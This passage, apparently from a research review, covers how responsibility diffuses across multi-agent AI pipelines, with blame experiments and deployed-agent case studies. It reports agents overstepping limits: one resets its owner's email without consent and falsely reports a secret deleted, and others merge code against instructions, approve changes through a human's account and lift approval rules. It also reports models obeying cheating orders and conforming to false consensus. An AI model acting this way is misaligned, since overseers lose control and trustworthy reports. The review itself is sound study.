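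To see which parts of the mechanism mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mechanism | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| No explicit duty for the agent that delegates | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duty for the agent that accepts | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No tracking of each commitment's status | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No record of which commitments depend on others | 60.8 | 68.9 |
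| No structured messages | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Both duties contributed, and the delegating agent's duty added about 12 points to the task score. But removing the structured messages lowered the score most, so part of the benefit probably comes from clearer communication in general. These comparisons used one benchmark and one model.

The responsibility score counts failures that produce a visible sign, such as an error message from a tool, and a quarter of it is task completion. It therefore doesn't measure who should answer for a harm. The clinic's leak caused no error message and passed every test, so an agent could have had a perfect record on reported failures and still missed it. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the team from one agent with all the tools to 16 agents sharing them, and their mechanism had the highest task scores at every team size. That comparison measured task performance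 and speed, so it doesn't show whether working in a team made agents less careful. The commitment records could still be useful after a leak because they would show who delegated what to whom.

### Changing the wording and dividing the work

The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why dividing the work mattered so much while Arslan found no sign that collective wording about responsibility weakened alarms more as the number of companies grew. Srinivasan and colleagues took a job that one agent could do and split it among eight coders. Arslan changed only a paragraph of each agent's instructions. Every agent still handled one link in the supply chain, monitored the same things, and had the same duty to report problems.

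Each supply-chain agent had the relevant documents and orders to report anything wrong, which may have limited how much responsibility could diffuse. A coder assigned one module, by contrast, had no instruction to run the complete program, so it could overlook a fault in the whole without neglecting its task. Arslan also did not test a single agent running the entire chain, so the experiment could not have detected a loss from dividing the work. The main outcome was whether any of the six agents raised an alarm, and Arslan acknowledges that this masked effects on individual agents.

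Together, the results suggest that what an agent has to look at matters more than whether its instructions describe responsibility as shared. The message that made every coder responsible failed, which fits this explanation. The explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different tasks and models. A cleaner test would give the supply chain first to one agent and then to six, with and without the duty to report.

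### Imaginary auditors

An agent might also take less care because it believes that others are checking. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested something close to this with a single model, whose prompt described other models that never took part.

The model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through about 500 tokens (word fragments) of distracting log entries. Every prompt began with a wrong code. Some versions also told the model that one named auditor would check the answer and correct any errors. Others named two, three or five auditors and stated that they had already agreed on the wrong code. Shehata and Li embedded the puzzle in text from three existing benchmarks and ran 22,500 trials. The table shows how often the model gave the right code in five of the nine combinations of model and background text.

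| Model and background text | No auditors | One, with no stated view | Two, agreed on the wrong code | Five, agreed on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, general research questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, general research questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software issues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

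The prospect of one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations, the exception being GPT-5.4 with conversations as background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected throughout. Shehata and Li conclude that the supposed agreement caused the collapse, rather than the presence of auditors. That makes the result look more like conformity than the bystander effect named in the paper's title. Five auditors also usually lowered accuracy less than two did, whereas a bystander effect should grow with the number of bystanders.

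Shehata and Li nevertheless propose a law under which a model's independence decays exponentially as social pressure rises. They have not fitted the law's parameters, and their design makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of auditors, because going from one auditor to two also introduced the claim of agreement. A prompt with two auditors who state no view, or with one auditor who endorses the wrong code, would separate the effects of these two changes.

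GPT-5.4 sometimes cited the evidence for the right answer but still gave the wrong one. With software issues as background and two auditors, its written reasoning scored 68% for citing the relevant facts, but only 23% of its answers were right. In the same setting, its accuracy was 21% when the prompt listed a Claude auditor before a GPT one and 31% when the order was reversed.

The risk for the clinic is that a checking agent may read a message such as "two checkers have already approved this" and pass a change it would otherwise have flagged. In most of these trials, knowing that another check existed had little effect on an agent, but being told the result could have a severe effect. A rule-based simulation should therefore distinguish between the two cases.

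### Discussing a dilemma

Actual discussion between agents can change their judgement even when the work isn't divided among them. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models, each working alone or with one or two copies of itself. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree. Each agent rated how acceptable the proposed action was, from 1 to 7.

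In groups, models rated it as more acceptable to directly harm one person to benefit several, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five others. In these "personal" dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 80% greater in a group than alone. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

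Human groups shift in the same direction as the AI groups, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. No single explanation fit all the models. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best result, while groups of Llama 3.3 agents also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results.

These are ratings of imaginary actions. Every agent saw the whole dilemma, so narrow assignments can't explain the shift. Still, the shift is a reason to be cautious about using discussion as a safeguard. In the sepsis task, a group chat brought some improvement with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but none with Opus 4.6. Discussion among the clinic's agents might reveal a fault that each had missed, or it might make them more comfortable with a harm that each would have rejected alone.

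### The number of agents

Most of these experiments compare a single agent with teams of only one or two sizes, so they could miss an effect that doesn't grow steadily with each additional agent. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups from two agents to many thousands in a simple naming game. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words, such as "her" and "his", and gain points if they match or lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The rules don't require the whole group to agree, but it nearly always settles on one word.

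Running a language model for every choice in a group of thousands would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory, and used those probabilities in a simulation. The simulation closely matched groups in which language models made the choices directly. It is unusual among the rule-based simulations of blame and silence because its agents' fixed probabilities come from measurements of language models.

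Interaction could strengthen or reverse agents' individual preferences, or create a preference where they had none. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also became more predictable as groups grew, and beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

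The game has no task to divide and no harm to prevent, so its thresholds don't directly measure responsibility. They do show that a result from one group size may not hold for another, even with the same model and rules. The sepsis experiment used eight coders, so a modeller can't simply scale its 59-point gap down to the clinic's single coding agent and single checking agent. Repeating the experiment with two, four and sixteen coders would show whether safety declines gradually or drops at a particular size, which a modeller would need to know before choosing an equation for the decline.

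## Experiments with people who delegate to machines or judge those who do

The clinic's pipeline begins with a product manager who hands over a task and ends with an engineer who approves the result. If patients' names leak, a regulator, a court or the patients may judge both. A simulation therefore also needs rules for how people delegate, supervise and blame. Economists and psychologists have measured some of this behavior, mostly in experiments with one person, one delegate and small stakes.

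### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by letting someone else make an unpopular decision. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave 9 each to the first two players and 1 each to the others. The first player could choose a division or leave the choice to the second player, who gained as much from the unfair division. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the rest of the group.

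First players who chose the unfair division themselves were punished by an average of 4.27 points. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they were punished by 1.31 points and the second player by 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of 36 first players delegated, compared with 17% of 35 in a version without punishment. When groups with changing members played ten rounds, the punishers did not become harsher towards people who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

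In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die that chose the unfair division 40% of the time. When it did, the first player received 2.98 points of punishment, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair division directly. Delegating to the die reduced punishment less than delegating to a person did. An AI agent makes a choice, as a person does, but like the die it has no money to lose.

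Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that a modeller could apply to a chain:

responsibility of *i* = rise in the probability of harm due to *i* / total rise due to all the players

The formula gives a score of 0 to a player who lowered the probability, and it leaves out chance events such as the die. The formula explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29% for one based on unkind intentions.

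Suppose an observer puts the chance of a leak at 1% before the product manager delegates the task and 3% afterwards. The coding agent's public copy raises it to 50%, and the engineer's approval raises it to 100%. If we leave out the other agents, the product manager gets 2% of the responsibility, the coding agent 47% and the engineer 51%. But if the observer treats the coding agent like a die and assigns it no responsibility, the product manager gets 4% and the engineer 96%, nearly double her earlier share for the same action.

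Unlike the Shapley value, this measure can assign responsibility to nobody. Someone who expects most first players to be unfair will think that delegating to the die lowers the risk of an unfair division. If the die then picks that division, nobody is responsible. Half the people whom Bartling and Fischbacher asked about their expectations held beliefs that imply this result, yet players who delegated to the die still received substantial punishment. People may therefore punish someone even when nobody is responsible under this measure.

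Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In *Shifting Blame: Experimental Evidence of Delegating Communication* (2018), when there was room to shift blame, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more if a spokesperson announced an unfair division. Spokespersons were more likely than decision makers to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and listeners seem to have taken this as an attempt to shift blame.

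### Telling a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people privately rolled a die ten times and earned one US cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report them.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
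|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine did so, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial and the example data let people get a dishonest result without stating the lie explicitly. These interfaces also offered different numbers of options, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the average reported roll.

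The clinic's product manager asked for a faster page and left the method to the agents, which is similar to using the dial. But the manager gains nothing from a leak, so the 15% figure can't be used to predict careless instructions. The figure would be more relevant if a manager earned a bonus for speed and could get it by having the agents skip a privacy review.

When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar test, people decided how much income to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less than human agents, 82.9% versus 85.0%.

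Human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so anyone simulating current models would have to measure these rates again.

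A difference in obedience could grow along a delegation chain. If three human agents each passed on a dishonest order 40% of the time, the order would reach the end of the chain in 6% of cases. If each agent passed it on 95% of the time, it would reach the end in 86%. These figures assume that the agents decide independently, but copies of one model probably would not. Köbis and colleagues tested agents only one at a time.

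### Feeling in control beside a machine

People who supervise a machine may feel less responsible for the result and so check it less carefully. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) measured a related feeling by asking people to rate their control over the result of a task from 1 to 100. People had to stop a growing circle on a screen before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby", a program that could also stop it. They lost fewer points for stopping it late than for stopping it early, but lost the most if it turned red.

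Le and colleagues also used an indirect measure called temporal binding. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they caused the effect themselves. After each trial, participants held down a key for the length of time they thought had passed between a tone and the circle's change of colour. A lower ratio of estimated to actual time means stronger binding.

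| Measure | Alone | Bobby only watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | not tested | 63.5 |
| Rated control, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Estimated/actual time, first experiment | 0.98 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Estimated/actual time, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When a partner could act, people reported less control, but their sense of timing suggested a stronger link between their action and its effect. Rated control fell by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, while binding, the timing measure, changed by 0.24 and 0.28. The drop in control appeared even though the analysis included only circles that participants had stopped themselves.

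The evidence on rated control is firmer than the evidence on binding. Control ratings fell when Bobby could act but not when Bobby only watched, whereas binding did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Researchers also dispute whether binding measures a sense of agency, because some have found it with involuntary movements. A modeller could reasonably use the ratings and leave out binding.

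The ratings don't show that people neglected the task. In the first experiment, people stopped 82% of the circles when alone and 68% with Bobby, but Bobby stopped some before they could. Detecting behavioural diffusion would require comparing how often the circle turned red in the two conditions because nobody acted. People also used the slider to rate their control, which is not quite the same as responsibility.

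The type of partner may not matter much. The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* reports lower ratings of control whether people believed their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. The number of partners might matter more. In *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, Dolan (2026) quotes Le as asking what would happen with two or more.

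A supervisor who feels less responsible does not necessarily hold someone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Software that limited their choice of interventions did not change how responsible they held the AI or its developer. A simulation that transferred a fixed amount of felt responsibility from the engineer to the checking agent would therefore need other evidence to justify the transfer.

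### Blaming a leader who was not involved

Suppose the clinic's director resigns after the leak and a new one starts the next day. The new director did not cause the leak and could not have prevented it. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) found in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* that people may blame such a leader anyway, especially in Japan.

In one of their studies, 56 students in the United States and 60 in Japan read about a child who got food poisoning because a school cook forgot to refrigerate eggs. In one version, the principal had joined the school only after the accident. On a scale from 1 to 4, the Japanese students rated this principal's responsibility at 2.16 and the American students at 1.29. The Japanese students were also more willing to cut the new principal's pay, at 1.84 versus 1.03. In both countries, the cook got the most blame.

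Zemba and colleagues explain this by proposing that people first blame the organisation and then extend the blame to whoever represents it. In a survey of 325 adults in a city near Tokyo, people blamed a speeding driver's new manager more if the driver had been working (2.06 out of 4) than if he had been off duty (about 1.5). Ratings of the company's responsibility statistically accounted for this difference.

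In their third study, two factories each released a harmless waste into a lake, where the wastes combined into a poison that nobody could have predicted. Two coding agents can similarly cause a leak together through changes that are harmless separately. The 162 students rated the responsibility of the factories' chief executives from 0 to 10. The Japanese students gave an average of 6.93 when the factories belonged to companies that stayed separate and 8.41 when the companies later merged, although the merger could not have caused the pollution. The Americans gave an average of 4.96 after a merger, which was no higher than their rating for separate companies.

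If responsibility requires someone to have known how to prevent the harm, the pollution would be a responsibility gap, but most of these students held the executives at least partly responsible. A simulation could therefore correctly show a gap under its own definition even when the public would find someone to blame. The size of this effect probably depends on the country, and the studies are twenty years old.

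### Dividing blame among user, developer and AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the user had specified, and participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
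|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The user ordered the hacking, and an AI planner directed an AI tool | 93 | 48 (planner), 50 (tool) |
| The user asked for money, and an AI planner chose hacking and directed an AI tool | 28 | 70 (planner), 79 (tool) |

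The last two rows come closest to a delegation chain with two AI agents. The planner was a language model that turned the request into steps, and the tool carried them out, similar to an orchestrator and a coding agent. Splitting the AI into a planner and a tool lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28 when the user had not chosen the means, even though participants could have given everyone full blame. The split did not lower blame for a user who had ordered the hacking.

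The drop from 50 to 28 is less certain than it looks in the table. The unsplit and split versions came from separate studies, with 56 and 80 people in the relevant groups, so the participants may have differed in other ways. The planner and tool were parts of one AI system, while an orchestrator and a coding agent could come from different companies. Adding a third and fourth agent would show whether the user's blame keeps falling.

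If the result holds, vague delegation has two dangers. The dial in the die-rolling study made it easier to request cheating, and users who made vague requests also received less blame when the AI did something illegal. Adding another AI agent might reduce that blame further, which would give people a reason to delegate through longer chains.

Observers don't always blame machines more than people. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person chose hacking, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 26. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people in all. In the first two, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, by about the same amount for humans and machines.

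Adding a developer that had skipped its security tests also lowered ratings of the user when the AI chose the means, but it hardly affected ratings of the AI. A model that divides a fixed total of blame would not reproduce this pattern, because it would reduce everyone's blame when a new party joined.

Courts have to divide a fixed total of fault, and an AI system can't be one of the parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 people in the US as mock jurors to see where the AI's share would go. Each judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. They then learned that the AI could not legally bear fault and divided the full 100% again among the other three.

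Of the 190 people who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) initially assigned some fault to the AI. Three of them began with the same division of fault for one case (10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI) but then dealt with the AI's 15% in different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
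| Scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifted fault towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should take on all of the AI's blame, the second and third participants both let some of it leak to the victim and user. By that standard, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If scaling up is acceptable, only the third participant's answer counts as leakage, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 judgements (27%). Because the shares had to add up to 100%, the AI's share was always reassigned, but often not entirely to the deployer.

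All the participants learned that the AI could not bear fault. No comparison group judged the cases twice without learning this, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts.

The mock jurors also tested a rule that a simulation could use. It ranks each party that unintentionally helped cause a harm by whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. When two parties had different ranks, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled. But parties with identical answers on duty and ability received shares within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. The rule is therefore better at predicting which party will get more fault than at predicting how much each will get.

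### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish compares the nearest human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology instead of the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having little control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes and is blamed for missing one. It also cites Elish's analysis of an air crash in which the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, leaving the pilot as the only part of the system that could have failed.

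The experiments support some of this. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means. It was still 49 when the AI also chose the goal, so people gave substantial blame to a user who had chosen neither. The mock jurors sometimes shifted the AI's fault to the user, as the crumple zone idea would predict, but they also shifted it to the victim.

Other results don't fit the idea of a crumple zone that protects the technology. When the AI chose the means, people blamed it more than the user, and they also considered the developer a major cause. These results suggest that a crumple zone may depend partly on who is available to blame. An investigator who can name only people might blame the clinic's engineer for a fault that an ordinary observer would attribute mainly to the coding agent.

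Elish's idea is mainly about a person who approves an AI's work at the end of a chain, and none of these scenarios includes one. A direct test would give mock jurors two versions of the clinic's leak. The engineer would have 15 minutes to read the change in one version and 90 seconds in the other, because forty more changes were waiting. If the jurors blamed her equally in both, that would be strong evidence of a crumple zone.

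### Figures a modeller could use

Most of these figures describe a single hand-off, so a modeller can use them as starting values but would need new measurements for a longer chain.

| Parameter | Measured value | Use in a longer chain |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for an unfair choice (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 points if made directly, 1.31 if delegated to a person | Unknown after a second hand-off, or with an AI delegate |
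| Honest instructions to a machine (Köbis and colleagues) | About 75% with rules, 50% with example data, 15% with a goal | Only where a person who gains from cheating gives the instructions |
| Obedience to an order to cheat (Köbis and colleagues) | About 25–40% for people, 60–95% for AI | Needs current models and a test of whether agents refuse together |
| Fall in rated control beside a machine (Le and colleagues) | 5 to 10 points out of 100 | One partner only, and no measured link to missed faults |
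| Blame on a user when the AI chose the means (Carro and Lagnado) | 50 with one AI part, 28 with two | The closest to a chain, but two points don't give a curve |
| Judgements in which the AI's fault moved to the victim or user (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues) | 27% or 73%, depending on the standard | Likely to change as more companies and people become available to blame |
| Responsibility of an uninvolved leader (Zemba and colleagues) | 2.16 out of 4 in Japan, 1.29 in the US | May carry over, since it depends on the leader's role, but varies by country |

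## Observations of deployed agent systems

Unlike most of the experiments, working systems can receive requests from strangers, their owners are often absent, and an agent may be able to change the rules it works under. Published records of such systems are scarce, but they include a live laboratory and a startup whose pipeline closely resembles the clinic's.

### Six agents in a live laboratory

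In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own virtual machines, email, file storage and access to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people and agents could also send it requests. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

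In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner. She then asked Ash to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. The researcher agreed, then confirmed when Ash asked again, and Ash did the reset without the owner's knowledge. The owner had to reinstall the mail software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

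Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault (the researcher, Ash, the owner, the developers of the agent software and the company that trained the model) but don't choose among them. Three pass the counterfactual test because they could have prevented the mistake: the researcher by not asking, Ash by declining, and the owner by limiting what Ash could change. The developers and the model company could only have made the mistake less likely. The case is therefore one of formal diffusion rather than a responsibility gap, even if only people count as candidates.

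It was a test among colleagues, so the owner said little more than "You broke my toy". The harshest judgement came from an agent outside the laboratory, which put Ash on an "arrests" list for deleting the password without authorisation, although the person who supplied the password had asked for it to be deleted.

In another case, someone other than the owner asked Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days at the owner's expense, and Flux set up a background task with no end date. Either agent could have ended the exchange by not replying. The researchers got the idea for this test from an earlier accident, in which an owner shut Flux down, thinking two agents were stuck in a loop, when a user had been prompting them every few messages.

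These cases show that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures, not estimating their rate. They also can't show behavioural diffusion, because nobody gave the same job to an agent working alone. In one case, a second agent helped. An agent called Mira had agreed to move a file for a researcher, while another, Doug, had refused the same request. When the two discussed it, Doug warned Mira, and Mira said it would stop complying.

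### A pipeline much like the clinic's

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes loan-analysis software. Manji leads the startup's three-person engineering team and directed many of its AI agents. An orchestrator agent assigned work and merged finished changes into the shared code, other agents wrote the code, and a project-management agent reviewed it. Manji linked agents to 657 of the 786 merged changes.

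From 3 October 2026, every change to the main code needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 changes in the next two weeks met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as Manji's. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work in the change itself.

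Manji had made some of these decisions and told the agent to enter them, and had left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person decided on, though this doesn't prove there was a responsibility gap. Under a counterfactual test, Manji would be responsible for all 71, because Manji could have refused any of them, but the test wouldn't show whether a person had looked at the code.

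The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but agents also helped with some of them. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve.

Agents could also suspend the approval rule. On 25 September, an agent lifted it for administrators, merged nine changes with its helper agents, and then restored it. The formal models take each agent's powers as fixed, but at Bashi an agent could switch off the setting that let engineers block a change. A modeller who gives the clinic's engineer a veto should therefore check who can disable it.

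In August, an agent with instructions to do research and take no action merged two changes. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. In October, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that they include a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of the changes. The engineer could have withheld approval and whoever merged the changes could have waited, so each meets the counterfactual condition.

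Manji describes no penalty for anyone in either case. The usual response to an agent's mistake was a new written rule. In Cranefield and Oren's rescue-robot example, a changed rule was the consequence that made the agent accountable. At Bashi, 35 of 45 such rules existed only as text that later agents might read, and three had full technical enforcement.

An outside forum, such as an auditor, may still ask for an account. Bashi is preparing for SOC 2, an independent audit of a company's security controls, and Manji expects the auditor to treat the 71 approvals as the technical lead's own. That would resemble a moral crumple zone, except that Manji set up the arrangement and could have changed it. The study covers one small company, and its author directed the agents and manages the two engineers who answered its questions. But it is unusually detailed because Manji could match GitHub's records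 to transcripts of what the agents did.

### How much reviewing people do

The capacity models require data on how many changes a reviewer handles, how long each one takes and how often the reviewer just approves it. Bashi's engineers approved a median of 6.5 changes on days when they approved any. At the clinic engineer's 15 minutes per change, that would take a little over an hour and a half, but GitHub doesn't record how long they spent. After the approval rule applied to everyone, reviewers formally requested changes on 5.2% of submissions, up from 2.7%. They may also have asked for fixes in comments, so the remaining 94.8% did not necessarily all go in unchanged.

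When Manji asked the engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line, one answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. A reviewer may therefore leave code unread even when the workload looks manageable, and a model based only on volume would not capture this.

Public projects provide larger samples. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of their refactoring changes (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. The rate for agents has been falling. Projects seem to skip review where they see little risk, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts. A simulation that used one review rate for all changes would therefore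 probably be wrong about which changes go unreviewed.

When people do review agents' changes, they discuss them more than human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers wanted, among other things, an identifiable person to own an AI-written change after the merge. They did not reject changes merely because AI wrote them.

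The time between submission and merging is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) both found that agents' changes merged faster than people's, but *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found a longer median time for agents. It also notes that delays depend on queues, automated tests and release schedules. A change that merges in five minutes may have been simple, or nobody may have read it, so merge time is a poor measure of reviewing to use in a model.

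By Anthropic's own figures, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025 (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*). Claude writes about 80% of the merged code, and people are responsible for the final approval. If they spent no more time on approvals than before, each line would get about an eighth as much attention as before.

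Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that reviews code changes. The agents found problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures would help a modeller set the rate of false alarms, but not *q*, the share of real leaks that the clinic's checking agent flags, because that requires a count of the faults the agents missed.

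The monitoring company Honeycomb reports that as agents wrote more of its code, its merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. One might have expected incidents to jump if Honeycomb had crossed the kind of capacity threshold Romanchuk and Bondar describe. But the proportional rise doesn't rule out that engineers understood less of what they approved, because automated tests, for example, may have caught more faults.

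An approval log may not show that a reviewer is overloaded. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the US health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, the clinic's engineer could approve 3,000 changes an hour, and the log would name her as the approver of each one.

### Kinds of failure in agent teams

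Knowing how a pipeline usually fails would help a modeller decide which hand-offs to represent in detail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, reports 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category.

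| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | The system's design or instructions, or an agent's failure to follow them | 42% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication and coordination between agents | 37% |
| Task verification | Checking of the result | 21% |

The categories suggest where to look for someone responsible, but they don't identify anyone. The clinic's leak is a verification failure because the checking agent ran tests that could not detect it, which points to that agent. It could also be a specification issue because the orchestrator never told the coding agent to keep the copy private, which points to the orchestrator or whoever designed the pipeline. The shares come from test tasks and older models, so the clinic shouldn't use them as forecasts.

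*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a later collection of 3,211 failed runs, which gives a better idea of how much data a deployed system would need. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all six broad categories of failure and 81% of the 26 specific kinds, but finding 99% of the specific kinds took 2,000 runs. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest. The clinic could therefore learn its common weaknesses from a few dozen failures and still have no example of the kind that causes its worst leak.

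Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures have no counterpart in the earlier list, and the same act can serve one person faithfully while failing another. Ash similarly kept a stranger's secret by destroying its owner's email setup. For such agents, a model of accountability has to specify whom each agent answers to, as well as who gave it the task.

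### Who the contracts make responsible

A company that uses AI agents has usually accepted terms that assign much of the responsibility. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers generally give users any rights the providers hold in the output, and make users responsible for checking it and for the consequences of using it. The documents treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much the agent did on its own.

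OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms say that users accept "Actions", such as manipulating software, at their own risk, and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover certain claims against them. OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over output, but not if they turned off or ignored the relevant safety features.

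Under these terms, the clinic would be responsible for the leak, although control was more divided. The product manager chose the goal, the coding agent chose the public address, and the engineer could have refused the change but may have had only 90 seconds to read it. The clinic would be responsible under the contract whether the engineer could refuse any change or only those that the checking agent flagged. Like a formula that always assigns all the blame, the contract can't be used to detect a responsibility gap.

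The terms apply only between the clinic and its provider, so they don't decide which member of staff must answer to the director, or what patients and regulators can demand. They also weaken the chain of recourse that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Under a liability limit like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, the clinic could recover very little, though a business contract might allow it to recover more.

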